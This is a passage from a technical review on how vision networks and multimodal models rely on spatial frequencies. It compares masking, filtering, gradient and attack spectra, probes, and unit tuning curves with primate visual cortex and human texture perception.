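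For this task, a channel wider than people's is not in itself a defect. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) compared 18 networks, one from each family in a standard software library, with five ideal observers, which are calculations that make the best possible use of the information in a noisy image. The networks' channels were about two octaves wide on average, but the ideal observers had no such band. They were most sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies, and their sensitivity declined as 1/f. Both people and networks therefore ignore some frequencies that are useful for the task.

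The networks also made poor use of the information they had. Their efficiency in white noise was about 7 × 10⁻⁵, so by the usual definition they needed about 14,000 times as much signal energy as an ideal observer. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues proposed that people gain robustness by giving up information outside a narrow band. Peiris and colleagues' result is nevertheless compatible with that proposal, because an ideal observer knows the noise statistics in advance and never faces an unexpected disturbance.

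There seem to be no critical band masking results for widely used multimodal language models, including the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models, or for image encoders released since the 2024 survey, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. The closest measurements test how well models detect simple patterns. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked multimodal language models about patterns of different frequency and contrast. Some models were most sensitive at intermediate frequencies, as people are, while others had sensitivity curves that were flat, only rose or only fell. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) includes tests in which noise with frequencies up to 12 cycles per degree masks a faint striped patch of 1.2 cycles per degree. These tests don't show which frequencies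 a model needs to recognise objects such as a bear or a chair.

It would not be difficult to repeat the human experiment almost exactly on a multimodal language model by showing it the 1,050 test images and asking it to choose one of 16 names for each. The main obstacle is that a commercial service may resize or compress an image before the model receives it, which can weaken the noise at 56 and 112 cpi and make the model seem immune to it. Enlarging the finished image, as Subramanian and colleagues did from 224 to 512 pixels for the brain scanner, keeps the number of cycles per image the same and makes the finest noise more likely to survive.

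## Cross-checking the result with filters, gradients and probes

The channel measured by critical band masking depends partly on how the answers are fitted, so it helps to check the result with methods that need only photographs and the network. These methods don't all measure the same kind of reliance, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

### Filtering the photographs

The oldest check is to remove frequencies from each colour channel with a Fourier mask, as described earlier, and measure accuracy again. For a low-pass image with a cutoff of r cycles per image (cpi), the mask is

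M_r(u, v) = 1 if √(u² + v²) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

A high-pass image uses the mask 1 − M_r. This mask also removes the mean brightness, which the experimenter has to add back for the network to receive a grey image rather than a nearly black one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made this test well known. They split photographs from CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, at r = 12. They show eight photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-pass version but wrongly from the low-pass version, although people can hardly tell the low-pass version from the original. They selected these eight, so the examples show that such images exist but not that they are common. "High" is also relative to image size. A 32-pixel image carries at most 16 cpi along one axis,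 so everything this test removed along the axes would count as coarse structure in a 224-pixel photograph.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on filtered images and tested them on the originals. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on low-pass images and 10.0%, or chance level, after training on high-pass images. Retraining shows what a network can learn from a band, but not what an existing network uses. The result also depends on the test images. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), networks trained to identify which dataset a photograph came from reached 79.2% accuracy with only high frequencies, 70.4% with only low frequencies and 82.0% with both.

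Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed one frequency band at a time. They divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy to make the removals comparable, using ten bands for larger images and five for small ones. The results varied greatly between datasets. Removing the third or fourth of the five bands hurt performance most on CIFAR-10, while the lower bands mattered most on a nine-class version of ImageNet. Network architecture affected how much performance dropped but hardly changed the pattern across bands.

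The ten bands had equal energy but unequal power, because Abello and colleagues define energy as the magnitude of a Fourier coefficient, not its square. If amplitude falls as 1/f, bands with equal summed amplitude are about equally wide in cpi, not in octaves. The second band then has ln 2 / ln(5/4) ≈ 3 times the power of the fifth, so removing it changes the image more. They correct for this by dividing each accuracy loss by the mean squared error of the removal, and this ratio was highest at middle to high frequencies in every dataset. But the ratio is biased towards weak bands whenever accuracy loss grows less than proportionally with the error. If the loss grows with the square root of the error, removing a band with a quarter of the power causes half the loss, which doubles the ratio. It is safer to remove the same power from every band.

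Similar experiments have led to opposite summaries, though both can be true. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) concludes that convolutional networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones, while Wang and colleagues stress that networks use high frequencies at all.

The main weakness of filtering is that it creates images unlike any in the training data. Accuracy can drop because the network has lost information it needs, or because the strange image disrupts its use of the information that remains. Filtering can even change the network's strategy. Wolff and colleagues blurred the input of an OpenCLIP model with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude at about 17 cpi. The model then made errors on the same images as people more often (agreement beyond chance rose from 0.28 to 0.37), and its shape bias rose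 from 0.60. A low-pass test therefore measures what the network does with only coarse structure, which may differ from what it does with the full photograph.

One control is to train a second network of the same design on the filtered images. If it performs well where the original fails, the remaining frequency bands contain enough information for the task. The original either never learned to use that information or failed because the filtered images differ from those it was trained on.

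It also helps to record the margin between the model's chosen answer and its strongest competitor, as well as whether the answer is right. Wani and colleagues filtered the images for vision-language models and found that this margin shrank smoothly long before the answer flipped. They also measured the smallest cutoff at which the answer flips, but this suits only high-pass images. With a low-pass filter, the largest such cutoff would be informative, because a smaller cutoff removes more and the smallest one that flips the answer is often just the most severe filter tested.

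### Filtering and masking differ in people too

Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, ran both tests on the same three observers, all of them authors. In one test, they filtered the letters and measured the contrast at which people could still name them. In another, they left the letters intact and filtered the noise on top of them. For letters 1.3 degrees high, the two tests gave these bands:

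| Test | Centre (cycles per letter) | Width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered letters, no noise | 2.61 | 0.67 |
| Filtered letters in white noise | 2.21 | 1.12 |
| Intact letters in filtered noise | 3.20 | 2.10 |

The band centres are fairly close, but masking gives a band three times as wide as filtering does. For the largest letters, just adding white noise to the filtered letters moved the centre from 5.95 to 10.46 cycles per letter.

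Hall and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a neighbouring channel when noise covers the one they would normally use, which would widen the measured band. But earlier work by Majaj and colleagues, which Young and Smithson summarise, found that observers kept using the same channel under filtered noise and changed channel only when the letters themselves were filtered. The cause of the wider band is therefore unsettled, but a network whose band is two or three times as wide under masking as under filtering would be no more unusual than these three people.

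### The spectrum of the gradient

The gradient of a network's error with respect to the image gives the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels raises the error fastest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* turns it into a frequency profile:

1. For a photograph x with its correct label, compute the gradient J of the error with respect to every pixel.
2. Average J over the three colour channels and take its Fourier transform, F(J).
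3. Add up the power in rings one cpi wide and divide by the total without the mean: P_k = Σ_{ring k} |F(J)|² / Σ_{all rings} |F(J)|².
4. Average the profile over many photographs (the paper uses 1,000).

Step 2 works because the Fourier transform, scaled to preserve total power, only rotates the coordinate system. The transform of the gradient is therefore the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. Averaging the colour channels cancels opposite gradients in red and green, so sensitivity to that colour contrast disappears from the profile.

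In the paper, ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, most of all to middle ones. A vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and adversarially trained networks were sensitive mainly to low ones. The training data mattered as much as the network's design. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on photographs of house numbers were most sensitive to low ones.

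The profile is easy to misread because outer rings contain more coefficients. A white-noise gradient has the same average power at every frequency, yet on a 224-pixel grid about 80% of its total power would lie above 56 cpi and only 5% below 28 cpi. Its profile could be mistaken for strong reliance on fine detail. Dividing each ring's power by its number of coefficients shows whether the gradient is stronger at some frequencies than at others.

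The network's design can also add high frequencies to the gradient. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced them through a ResNet-50 and found a jump at every max-pooling step, where the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The gradient flows back through that one position and leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern cannot all reflect what the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. Striding, in which a filter skips positions, contributes as well. (A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches can have extra peaks at multiples of 224/16 = 14 cpi for the same reason.)

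To test whether the gradient's high frequencies mattered, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how a small change to the image would affect the network's output. The prediction was almost as good when they removed the high frequencies from the gradient. Those frequencies are still part of the true gradient, and an attack can exploit them, but they help little in predicting how the network responds to other changes. Before interpreting a profile, an experimenter should compute the same profile for an untrained copy of the network.

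Even a gradient free of such patterns measures something different from a filter. To a first approximation, removing the content x_b of band b changes the error by

L(x − x_b) − L(x) ≈ −⟨J, x_b⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The effect of a filter therefore depends on how much the photograph contains in the band, while the gradient profile ignores the photograph's own content. With amplitudes that fall as 1/f, a coefficient at 7 cpi is eight times as large as one at 56 cpi. Equal gradients at the two frequencies then go with very different effects of removal.

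Accuracies in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* show how far the two tests can diverge:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, below 7 cpi | ImageNet subset, unfiltered | ImageNet subset, below 20 cpi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 24.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 76.1% | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| With Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 32.4% | 84.8% | 36.7% |

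A network with low-frequency gradients can still depend on high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had low-frequency gradients and, as expected, lost little accuracy under the filter. On the 25-class ImageNet subset, however, it lost almost as much accuracy as the standard network. Training with noise also moved the gradient slightly towards low frequencies, but on the ImageNet subset it made the network much more dependent on detail above 20 cpi.

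### The spectrum of an attack

The frequencies of adversarial perturbations give a closely related profile. The experimenter attacks many photographs, subtracts each original from its attacked version to get the perturbation τ, and averages the perturbations' power spectra ring by ring. Shao and colleagues apply this method to brain-aligned networks, which a later section covers.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports that these perturbation spectra closely match the gradient profile. This is expected because the standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly steps along the gradient and then shrinks the perturbation τ back to the permitted size. The match is therefore not independent confirmation. However, attacks on networks with low-frequency gradients were concentrated at low frequencies, which refutes the common belief that adversarial perturbations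 are always high-frequency noise.

The limit on the attack also shapes the spectrum. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the usual attack keeps only the sign of the gradient. This turns a smooth gradient at 20 cpi into a square wave, which adds a component at 60 cpi with a ninth of the power of the 20 cpi component. A limit on the summed squared change avoids this. Profiles of different networks are comparable only if the attacks had the same kind of limit and the same size.

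Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, applied both ideas to CLIP. They first measured how strongly CLIP's error responds to the amplitude of each grating:

S(u, v) = average over images of |∂L / ∂|F(x)(u, v)||.

The response extended well into the middle and high frequencies. They then confined an attack to one band at a time and let it push CLIP's embedding, the list of numbers that summarises the image, as far as possible from its starting point:

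Δ_k = max [1 − cos(f(x), f(x + δ_k))], where δ_k contains only frequencies in band k.

When the pixel changes were small, attacks below 30 cpi moved the embedding little compared with the large shifts caused by attacks on higher bands. A low-frequency attack needed a per-pixel limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255.

Part of this difference would appear even in a network with no frequency preference. The region below 30 cpi contains only about 6% of the coefficients on a 224-pixel grid, and an attacker with more coefficients can find a more damaging direction. If the gradient resembles white noise, the effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of coefficients, so the band from 30 to 60 cpi would give √3 ≈ 1.7 times the effect of the band below it. The gap between 2/255 and 16/255 is probably too large for this to explain fully.

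Nie and colleagues conclude that CLIP gives disproportionate weight to middle and high frequencies in its predictions. Another of their results makes that doubtful. When they low-pass filtered 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs, the embeddings stayed close to the originals even under strong filtering, whereas those of attacked photographs changed abruptly. CLIP's summary of an ordinary photograph thus depends mostly on coarse structure, although a small, well-chosen disturbance at higher frequencies can overturn it. (A similar embedding doesn't guarantee the same answer, and they themselves warn that filtering erodes details needed for fine distinctions.)

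### Attribution maps

An attribution method produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered most for a network's decision. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, took the spectra of such maps for more than 150 networks and summarised each in one score:

Λ = Σ_ω ω · Ē(ω).

Here Ē(ω) is the share of the map's energy at frequency ω, so Λ is the map's average frequency. The energy is averaged around each ring, so Λ would be 56 cpi for a map of white noise on a 224-pixel grid. Summing the energy over each ring instead, as in the Fourier-sensitivity profile, would give about 74 cpi.

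Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower scores, and transformers scored somewhat lower than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Garity and colleagues take this to mean that better models depend more on low-frequency features. In a second test, they exchanged the phases of 5,000 images and checked whether the networks' answers followed the phase. The answers of more accurate networks followed it more often, but the best network reached only about half of human performance.

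The phase test is stronger evidence than the score Λ because it intervenes on the image. Λ describes where the important pixels lie, not the spatial frequency of the features they carry. If a network recognises a dog only by its fur, its map may mark the whole body as a smooth blob and get a low score, even though the network relies on fine detail. A network that uses a blurred outline could have a map of thin lines and a high score.

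All three attribution methods in the study use the gradient, so their results include the high frequencies that max-pooling and striding produce. Transformers have no max-pooling, which may partly explain their lower scores. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the gradient profile of the vision transformer above, which extended to high frequencies. The score is a quick way to sort many models, but a low value needs support from a filter or masking test.

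### Probing for band energies

Kitessa and Zhao fitted the linear probes described earlier to 8,000 photographs and tested them on 2,000 others. The correlation α_k between the predicted and true energy of band k measures how accessible the band is.

A layer that compresses its input will lose some accessibility whatever it has learned. To separate the two effects, they compare the layer with random projections of the same size. If z_V is the representation before the final step and z the one after it, the relative loss is

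D_k(z) = (α_k(z_V) − α_k(z)) / α_k(z_V),

and the Residual Spectral Loss is

RSL_k(z) = D_k(z) − average D_k of 20 random projections.

A positive RSL means the step loses more than compression alone would. The values are fractions of the earlier correlation, so 0.22 means the correlation fell by 22%. In CLIP, the final step is a learned projection into the space it shares with text. Its RSL stayed within about ±0.035 in every band, so the projection is neutral. DINOv2 has no such projection, and its output is the CLS token. The token's RSL was +0.10 to +0.22 across the bands, and was highest at low to middle frequencies.

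The contrast between DINOv2 and CLIP is less clear than it appears. For DINOv2, z_V is the average of the patch tokens and the output is the CLS token, so the "loss" compares two different summaries of the image. For CLIP, both representations come from the CLS token. On ImageNet, the mean correlation was nearly the same for DINOv2's CLS token (0.508) and the larger CLIP model's output (0.518). DINOv2 started from a higher value, 0.595, because its patch average held more information. The random baseline doesn't correct for this. DINOv2's output has as many dimensions as its input, so the baseline only rotates the representation, and the probe makes the same predictions after any rotation. DINOv2's RSL is therefore just the raw relative loss.

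A probe may also predict a band's energy from features that are only correlated with it. If dogs usually appear on grass, which has a lot of high-frequency energy, a probe can predict that energy from a representation of "dog". Predicting the band energies from the class labels alone would show how much this contributes.

Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HAFI-VLM*, examine the layers without a probe. They arrange the patch tokens of layer ℓ in their original grid, take the Fourier transform of each channel and average the power over channels to get P_ℓ. The share of band b is

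ρ_ℓ^b = Σ_{band b} P_ℓ / Σ_{all} P_ℓ.

CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels each had a different profile across the layers. A model's profile barely changed between six benchmarks with different image spectra, or when the researchers fine-tuned the encoder on questions about text in images. They call this rigidity and argue that it prevents the encoder from supplying the detail a particular question needs.

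These frequencies describe how tokens vary from patch to patch, not the detail in the image. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives a 16 × 16 grid, which can represent at most 8 cycles along each axis. A lawn of fine, uniform grass would produce nearly identical tokens and count as low-frequency, even if each token encoded the grass precisely. A stable profile is therefore weak evidence that an encoder ignores fine detail.

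Cui and colleagues' remedy better illustrates information that goes unused. They fed additional frequency information into the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, and adapted the first layers of its language model to the changed tokens. Accuracy on questions about text in images rose from 58.2% to 68.5%. Without the adaptation, it was 58.9%, and the model did slightly worse than the original on the other three benchmarks in that comparison. They report that leaving out the adaptation lowered scores by 7.8 points on average, but the scores they list give 6.7. The richer visual tokens helped only once the language model could use them, so a probe of the encoder alone could have found the new information without showing that, before the adaptation, it had almost no effect on the answers.

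### What each method can show

| Method | Is the band's information present? | Does removing the band matter? | Does disturbing the band matter? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical band masking | No | No | Yes, for random noise of the tested strength | Thresholds and curve fits distort the width |
| Low-pass, high-pass or single-band filtering | No | Yes | No | Filtered images are unfamiliar, and bands differ in power |
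| Retraining on filtered images | In the images, not in the original network | No | No | Shows what a band offers, not what the network uses |
| Fourier sensitivity | No | No | Yes, for very small changes | Max-pooling, striding and ring size add high frequencies |
| Perturbation spectrum | No | No | Yes, for the worst small change | Repeats the gradient result and depends on the attack's limit |
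| Attribution score | No | No | Only indirectly | Measures the layout of important pixels |
| Band-energy probe | Yes, if a linear formula can read it | No | No | The network may not use it |
| Layerwise token spectrum | No | No | No | Token frequency is not image frequency |

Other methods fit the same scheme. Fourier heat maps, which a later section uses to predict failures, are made by disturbing one frequency at a time. Pruning frequency components to expose shortcuts is a form of removal.

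When two methods disagree, a test that changes the image and records the network's answer should outweigh one that only analyses gradients or internal activity. The conclusion then depends on which test found an effect:

- **Disturbance matters, removal does not.** The network is vulnerable in the band but doesn't need it for ordinary images. CLIP's response to high frequencies looks like this.
- **Removal matters, noise does not.** Repeat both tests with the same pixel error, and compare the network with one trained on the filtered images. If the difference remains, the network needs the band's content but tolerates noise in it.
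- **Only the gradient or the attack finds an effect.** The band matters for tiny changes chosen to do harm. This does not justify a claim about random noise or ordinary photographs.
- **Only the probe finds the band.** The information is present, and nothing yet shows that the network uses it.

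## Measuring tuning inside a network and comparing it with visual neurons

Physiologists describe a visual neuron by its tuning curve, which plots the neuron's response against the spatial frequency or orientation of a pattern on a screen. An experimenter can measure the same kind of curve for a single unit of a network, such as one channel of a convolutional layer, and this is easier than in an animal because the unit responds identically every time. Like a linear probe, however, a tuning curve only describes activity inside the network, and a unit can respond most strongly to 40 cpi without affecting the network's answers.

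### From responses to a tuning curve

1. Choose the unit and the number that counts as its response, for example a channel's activation at the centre of the image.
2. Present gratings at every combination of frequency, orientation and phase, all with the same contrast. With random-phase textures, several random seeds take the place of the phases.
3. Subtract the response to a uniform grey image.
4. Combine the responses over phases or seeds, so that one number remains for each frequency and orientation.
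5. Find the orientation with the largest response and take the frequency curve at that orientation.
6. Fit a smooth curve. Its peak is the preferred frequency, and its full width at half height, in octaves, is the bandwidth.

Averaging a unit's responses over phase can erase its tuning. A unit that only adds up weighted pixel values responds to a grating with A cos(φ − φ₀), where φ is the phase of the grating and A depends on its frequency. The average over all phases is zero at every frequency, so the tuning curve is flat even if the unit is sharply tuned. The root mean square, A/√2, preserves the tuning. If the network sets negative responses to zero, the average is A/π, which also preserves it.

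Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, measured tuning in eight models of the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1). The models predict the recorded activity of neurons from what freely moving mice saw. Each passes video frames of 60 × 80 pixels through convolutional layers that end in 108 units. Lima and colleagues presented full-contrast gratings at 16 orientations, 16 phases and 8 frequencies from 0.01 to 0.32 cycles per pixel, which makes 2,048 images. They found each unit's preferred orientation, averaged over phase at that orientation, and fitted the frequency curve with the difference of two bells on an octave axis:

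R(f) = R₀ + A₁ exp(−(x − μ₁)² / 2σ₁²) − A₂ exp(−(x − μ₂)² / 2σ₂²), with x = log₂ f.

The second bell lets the curve fall faster on one side or dip below the baseline R₀. They ran each fit from five starting points, kept the best result and took the maximum of the fitted curve as the preferred frequency. The average preferred frequency was 0.126 ± 0.050 cycles per pixel. A row of 80 pixels covers 120 degrees of the mouse's view, or 1.5 degrees per pixel, so this equals 0.126/1.5 = 0.084 cycles per degree. They consider that broadly compatible with recordings from mouse V1.

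The fit has seven free parameters for eight data points. Even if the responses were random, a linear formula with seven parameters would explain 6/7 ≈ 86% of their variance on average, so requiring a fit to explain at least 10% excludes almost nothing. One can check the preferred frequency against the largest measured response, to within the grid's 0.7-octave spacing, but a bandwidth from such a fit would mean little. The 108 outputs can also be negative, and Lima and colleagues took the plain average over phase. For a nearly linear unit, positive and negative responses then mostly cancel, and the curve shows only a small nonlinear remainder.

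For a network with 224-pixel input, a better grid has ten frequencies in half-octave steps from 3.5 to 79 cpi. With 12 orientations and 8 phases, that makes 960 images. Fitting a single bell curve with four parameters (baseline, height, centre and width) then leaves enough data to test the fit. The grid should stay below 112 cpi, because the contrast of a grating at exactly that frequency depends on its phase.

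If orientation doesn't matter, concentric rings can replace the gratings. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (Tariq, Tursun and colleagues, 2018) used them on VGG-16 and averaged each channel's response over all positions. In a convolutional layer, this also averages over phase, because different positions receive different phases of the pattern.

### Orientation tuning in current transformers

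Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, applied the grating method to current vision transformers, including DINOv2, DINOv3, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. They presented gratings under a bell-shaped window at 36 orientations, 4 phases and 5 frequencies, and combined the phases by their root mean square. Most of their units come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For each unit, they kept the frequency with the sharpest orientation tuning and fitted

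r(θ) = b + A exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ₀) − 1]).

The curve falls to half its height above b at an angle of ½ arccos(1 − ln 2/κ) from the preferred orientation θ₀. This half-width was between 15 and 40 degrees in all the models, which is also the usual range in V1. (The formula works down to κ = (ln 2)/2, not ln 2 as the paper states. Software that follows the paper's text would record every half-width between 45 and 90 degrees as 90.)

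They also measured how well each layer as a whole preserves orientation, by correlating the difference in angle between two gratings with the difference between the layer's responses to them. In most models, this correlation rose and then fell with depth, in a pattern that depended more on the training method than on the size of the model. The DINO models sustained the correlation through 60% of their layers, whereas AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of an image, lost it after the first 10%. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, it was still rising in the last layer.

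These results provide little evidence about fine detail, because Mohan and colleagues give the highest frequency as 0.75 × P/2 cycles per image (cpi), where P is the width of a patch in pixels. That is 5.25 cpi for 14-pixel patches and 6 cpi for 16-pixel patches. If they meant cycles per patch, the limit would be 84 cpi in a 224-pixel image, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code first.

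Their count of selective units should also be interpreted with care. To test a unit, they shuffled the orientation labels and checked whether the real curve was more selective than the shuffled ones. But a network has no noise, so neighbouring orientations give similar responses and nearly any smooth curve passes the test. The selectivity index also subtracts the curve's minimum first, so a unit that varies between 1.000 and 1.001 can score as high as one that varies between 0 and 1. Experimenters should report the size of the modulation next to the index.

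### What a broadband texture adds

A grating contains one frequency and one orientation, so it can't show how a unit responds when several are present. It also has long parallel edges, so a unit that seems tuned to 28 cpi may instead be responding to long contours at that spacing. A random-phase texture has no such contours and presents many frequencies together.

For a linear unit, the grating measurements predict the response to a texture exactly. If the texture consists of gratings with amplitudes A_j and independent random phases, and H_j is the unit's response to grating j at an amplitude of 1, the variance of its response over random seeds is

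Var(r) = ½ Σ_j A_j² H_j².

A measured variance smaller than the formula predicts suggests that some frequencies suppress the response to others. This happens in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, where local response normalisation divides each unit's activity by that of its neighbours. A larger variance suggests that the frequencies reinforce one another. Rectification alone breaks the formula, so it is safest to apply the formula before rectification, or to compare the unit with a rectified linear unit of the same tuning.

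Textures measure bandwidth less precisely than gratings because a texture has a bandwidth of its own. If the unit and the texture both have bell-shaped bands on an octave axis, the squares of their widths add. In units of response variance, a unit 1.5 octaves wide would appear √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8 octaves wide with one-octave textures. It makes sense to find the preferred frequency and bandwidth with gratings, then use textures to test whether that tuning still holds for mixtures of frequencies.

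No published study seems to have measured the tuning of individual units in current vision models using textures with a parameterised envelope, such as Motion Clouds. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues came close when they showed filtered noise to multimodal language models, but they measured the models' answers, not the tuning of their units. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* compared foundation models with people on simple patterns and found rather irregular responses to contrast across frequencies, with DINOv2 closest to people. It is therefore unknown whether the frequency preferences of units in DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, measured with gratings, would predict their responses to complex textures such as gravel or cloth.

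### Frequency tuning in V1

Individual neurons in macaque V1 respond to a limited range of spatial frequencies, typically about 1.4 octaves wide in the 1982 recordings by De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell. Bandwidth in octaves doesn't depend on viewing distance, so researchers can compare it directly between neurons and network units. To compare preferred frequencies, they need to assign the image a width in degrees of visual angle. Lima and colleagues could do this because they knew the mouse's field of view.

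A filter's size limits which spatial frequencies its unit can be tuned to. An 11-pixel-wide filter, as in the first layer of AlexNet, fits a full cycle only at about 20 cycles per image (cpi) or higher, and a 3-pixel filter in VGG-16 only at about 75 cpi or higher. First-layer units in these networks therefore can't be sharply tuned to low frequencies, regardless of training.

Networks and brains may also differ in how many units they devote to each frequency band. A high-frequency band contains four times as many independent samples as the band an octave below it, so an efficient system would need four times as many detectors there. According to *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, however, V1 neurons that prefer high frequencies are only about as common as those that prefer low ones at the same distance from the centre of gaze. A comparison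 between a layer and V1 should therefore include the distribution of preferred frequencies as well as their average.

### Structured textures and V2

The next area, V2, differs from V1 mainly in its response to image structure. V1 neurons respond equally, on average, to Portilla-Simoncelli textures and their phase-scrambled copies, but V2 neurons respond more strongly to the textures, according to *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (2018). *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) describes the same difference and includes recordings from V4, the area after V2.

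The timing of the responses suggests that this preference arises in V2. According to *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* (2024), the preference is present in V2 from the start of the response but appears in V1 only later, perhaps through feedback. A model of V2 neurons as weighted sums of V1 inputs also preferred structured textures, so the preference may not require a deep network.

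Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, repeated the V2 experiment on a version of AlexNet. They used the same 15 families of textures as the physiologists, with 15 samples of each, and scaled the images to match the region of the image that a unit covers with that of a neuron. For each unit, they computed the modulation index

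M = (r_texture − r_noise) / (r_texture + r_noise),

which is 0 for equal responses and 1/3 when the structured texture drives the unit twice as strongly as the noise. The averages resembled those in cortex:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque (V1, V2) | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| AlexNet, trained (layers 1, 2) | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, trained layer 1, random layer 2 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
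| AlexNet, both layers random | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Two stages of filtering are therefore not enough without training. But the order of the texture families differed between AlexNet and V2, so Laskar and colleagues searched each layer for 103 units, as many as the recorded V2 neurons, whose average index came closest to V2's in all 15 families. The remaining errors, as the root of the summed squared differences over the 15 families, were:

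| Layer | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The explained variances in the paper imply two baselines for these errors. Giving every family an index of zero would produce an error of about 0.58, and giving every family V2's average would produce about 0.35. The first layer is thus no better than a layer with no preference for structure. Randomly chosen units from AlexNet's second layer had an error of 0.37, no better than using V2's average. Their indices partly followed V2's differences between families, with an explained variance of 0.40, but were too high on average.

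The search for matching units improved the fit, but the test for overfitting was lenient. Laskar and colleagues held out one image from each family and predicted the family's index from it, so the same 15 families appeared in both the fit and the test. The test shows that the chosen units respond consistently to new samples of a familiar texture, but they might not match V2 on a new kind of texture. Layer 2 also doesn't stand out in the table as the counterpart of V2. The large improvement comes at layer 2 in AlexNet and layer 3 in VGG-16, but layer 4 fits best in both.

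The modulation index works only if responses can't be negative. In a transformer, r_texture and r_noise may have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the denominator, which produces huge values. Dividing the difference between the two average responses by the standard deviation of the responses across samples avoids this.

Training on object photographs may not be the best way to obtain units like those in V2. In *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model*, Parthasarathy and Simoncelli (2020) built a two-stage network with fixed wavelet filters for V1 and 60 learned filters for V2. They trained it on unlabelled texture images to respond similarly across each image and differently between images. It matched macaque V2 responses to textures better than deep networks pretrained on photographs did.

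A preference for structure in single neurons doesn't fully explain what a monkey perceives. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (2024), two macaques judged whether images looked more like structured texture or noise. Individual V2 neurons came closer to the animals' accuracy than V1 neurons did, but both carried much less information than the animals' choices.

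### Changing the slope of the spectrum

Another way to compare networks with cortex is to change the slope of the images' power spectrum. Claman (2022), in *Comparing CNNs and the brain*, did this with AlexNet and VGG-16. Most layers responded most strongly when the slope was near that of natural photographs, but some early layers responded most to images with more high-frequency energy. In late layers, responses also levelled off at a higher contrast when the slope was natural. Claman reports that all these results agree qualitatively with those from visual cortex.

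Early layers have small filters, so their preference for high frequencies is unsurprising. The peak at the natural slope could mean that later units are tuned to the balance of coarse and fine energy, or only that images with a natural slope look more like the training photographs. Random-phase textures could help separate these explanations. If the response to textures of equal contrast also peaks at a power exponent α of about 2, the spectrum alone is enough to produce the peak. If the peak appears only with photographs, it depends on their phases.

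### Human sensitivity to fine texture

In their 2023 study, Lieber and colleagues measured how much structure a texture needs before people can tell it from noise. They mixed the statistics of a Portilla-Simoncelli texture with those of its matched noise in varying proportions. Three people, two of them authors, saw three images for 200 milliseconds each and judged whether the middle one was the same kind as the first or the last. Sensitivity is the reciprocal of the smallest share of structure they could detect.

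Between 10 and 100 cycles per image (cpi), each additional octave of detail roughly doubled sensitivity. In images 4 degrees wide, the improvement stopped at about 11 cycles per degree, although the textures contained structure up to 113 cpi, or 28 cycles per degree. If 11 cycles per degree is a limit of the eye and brain, all the structure should become usable once the image is 113/11 ≈ 10 degrees wide. Enlarging the images increased sensitivity until they were about 8 degrees wide, after which it levelled off. A joint fit to all the experiments gave a slightly higher limit of 13 cycles per degree.

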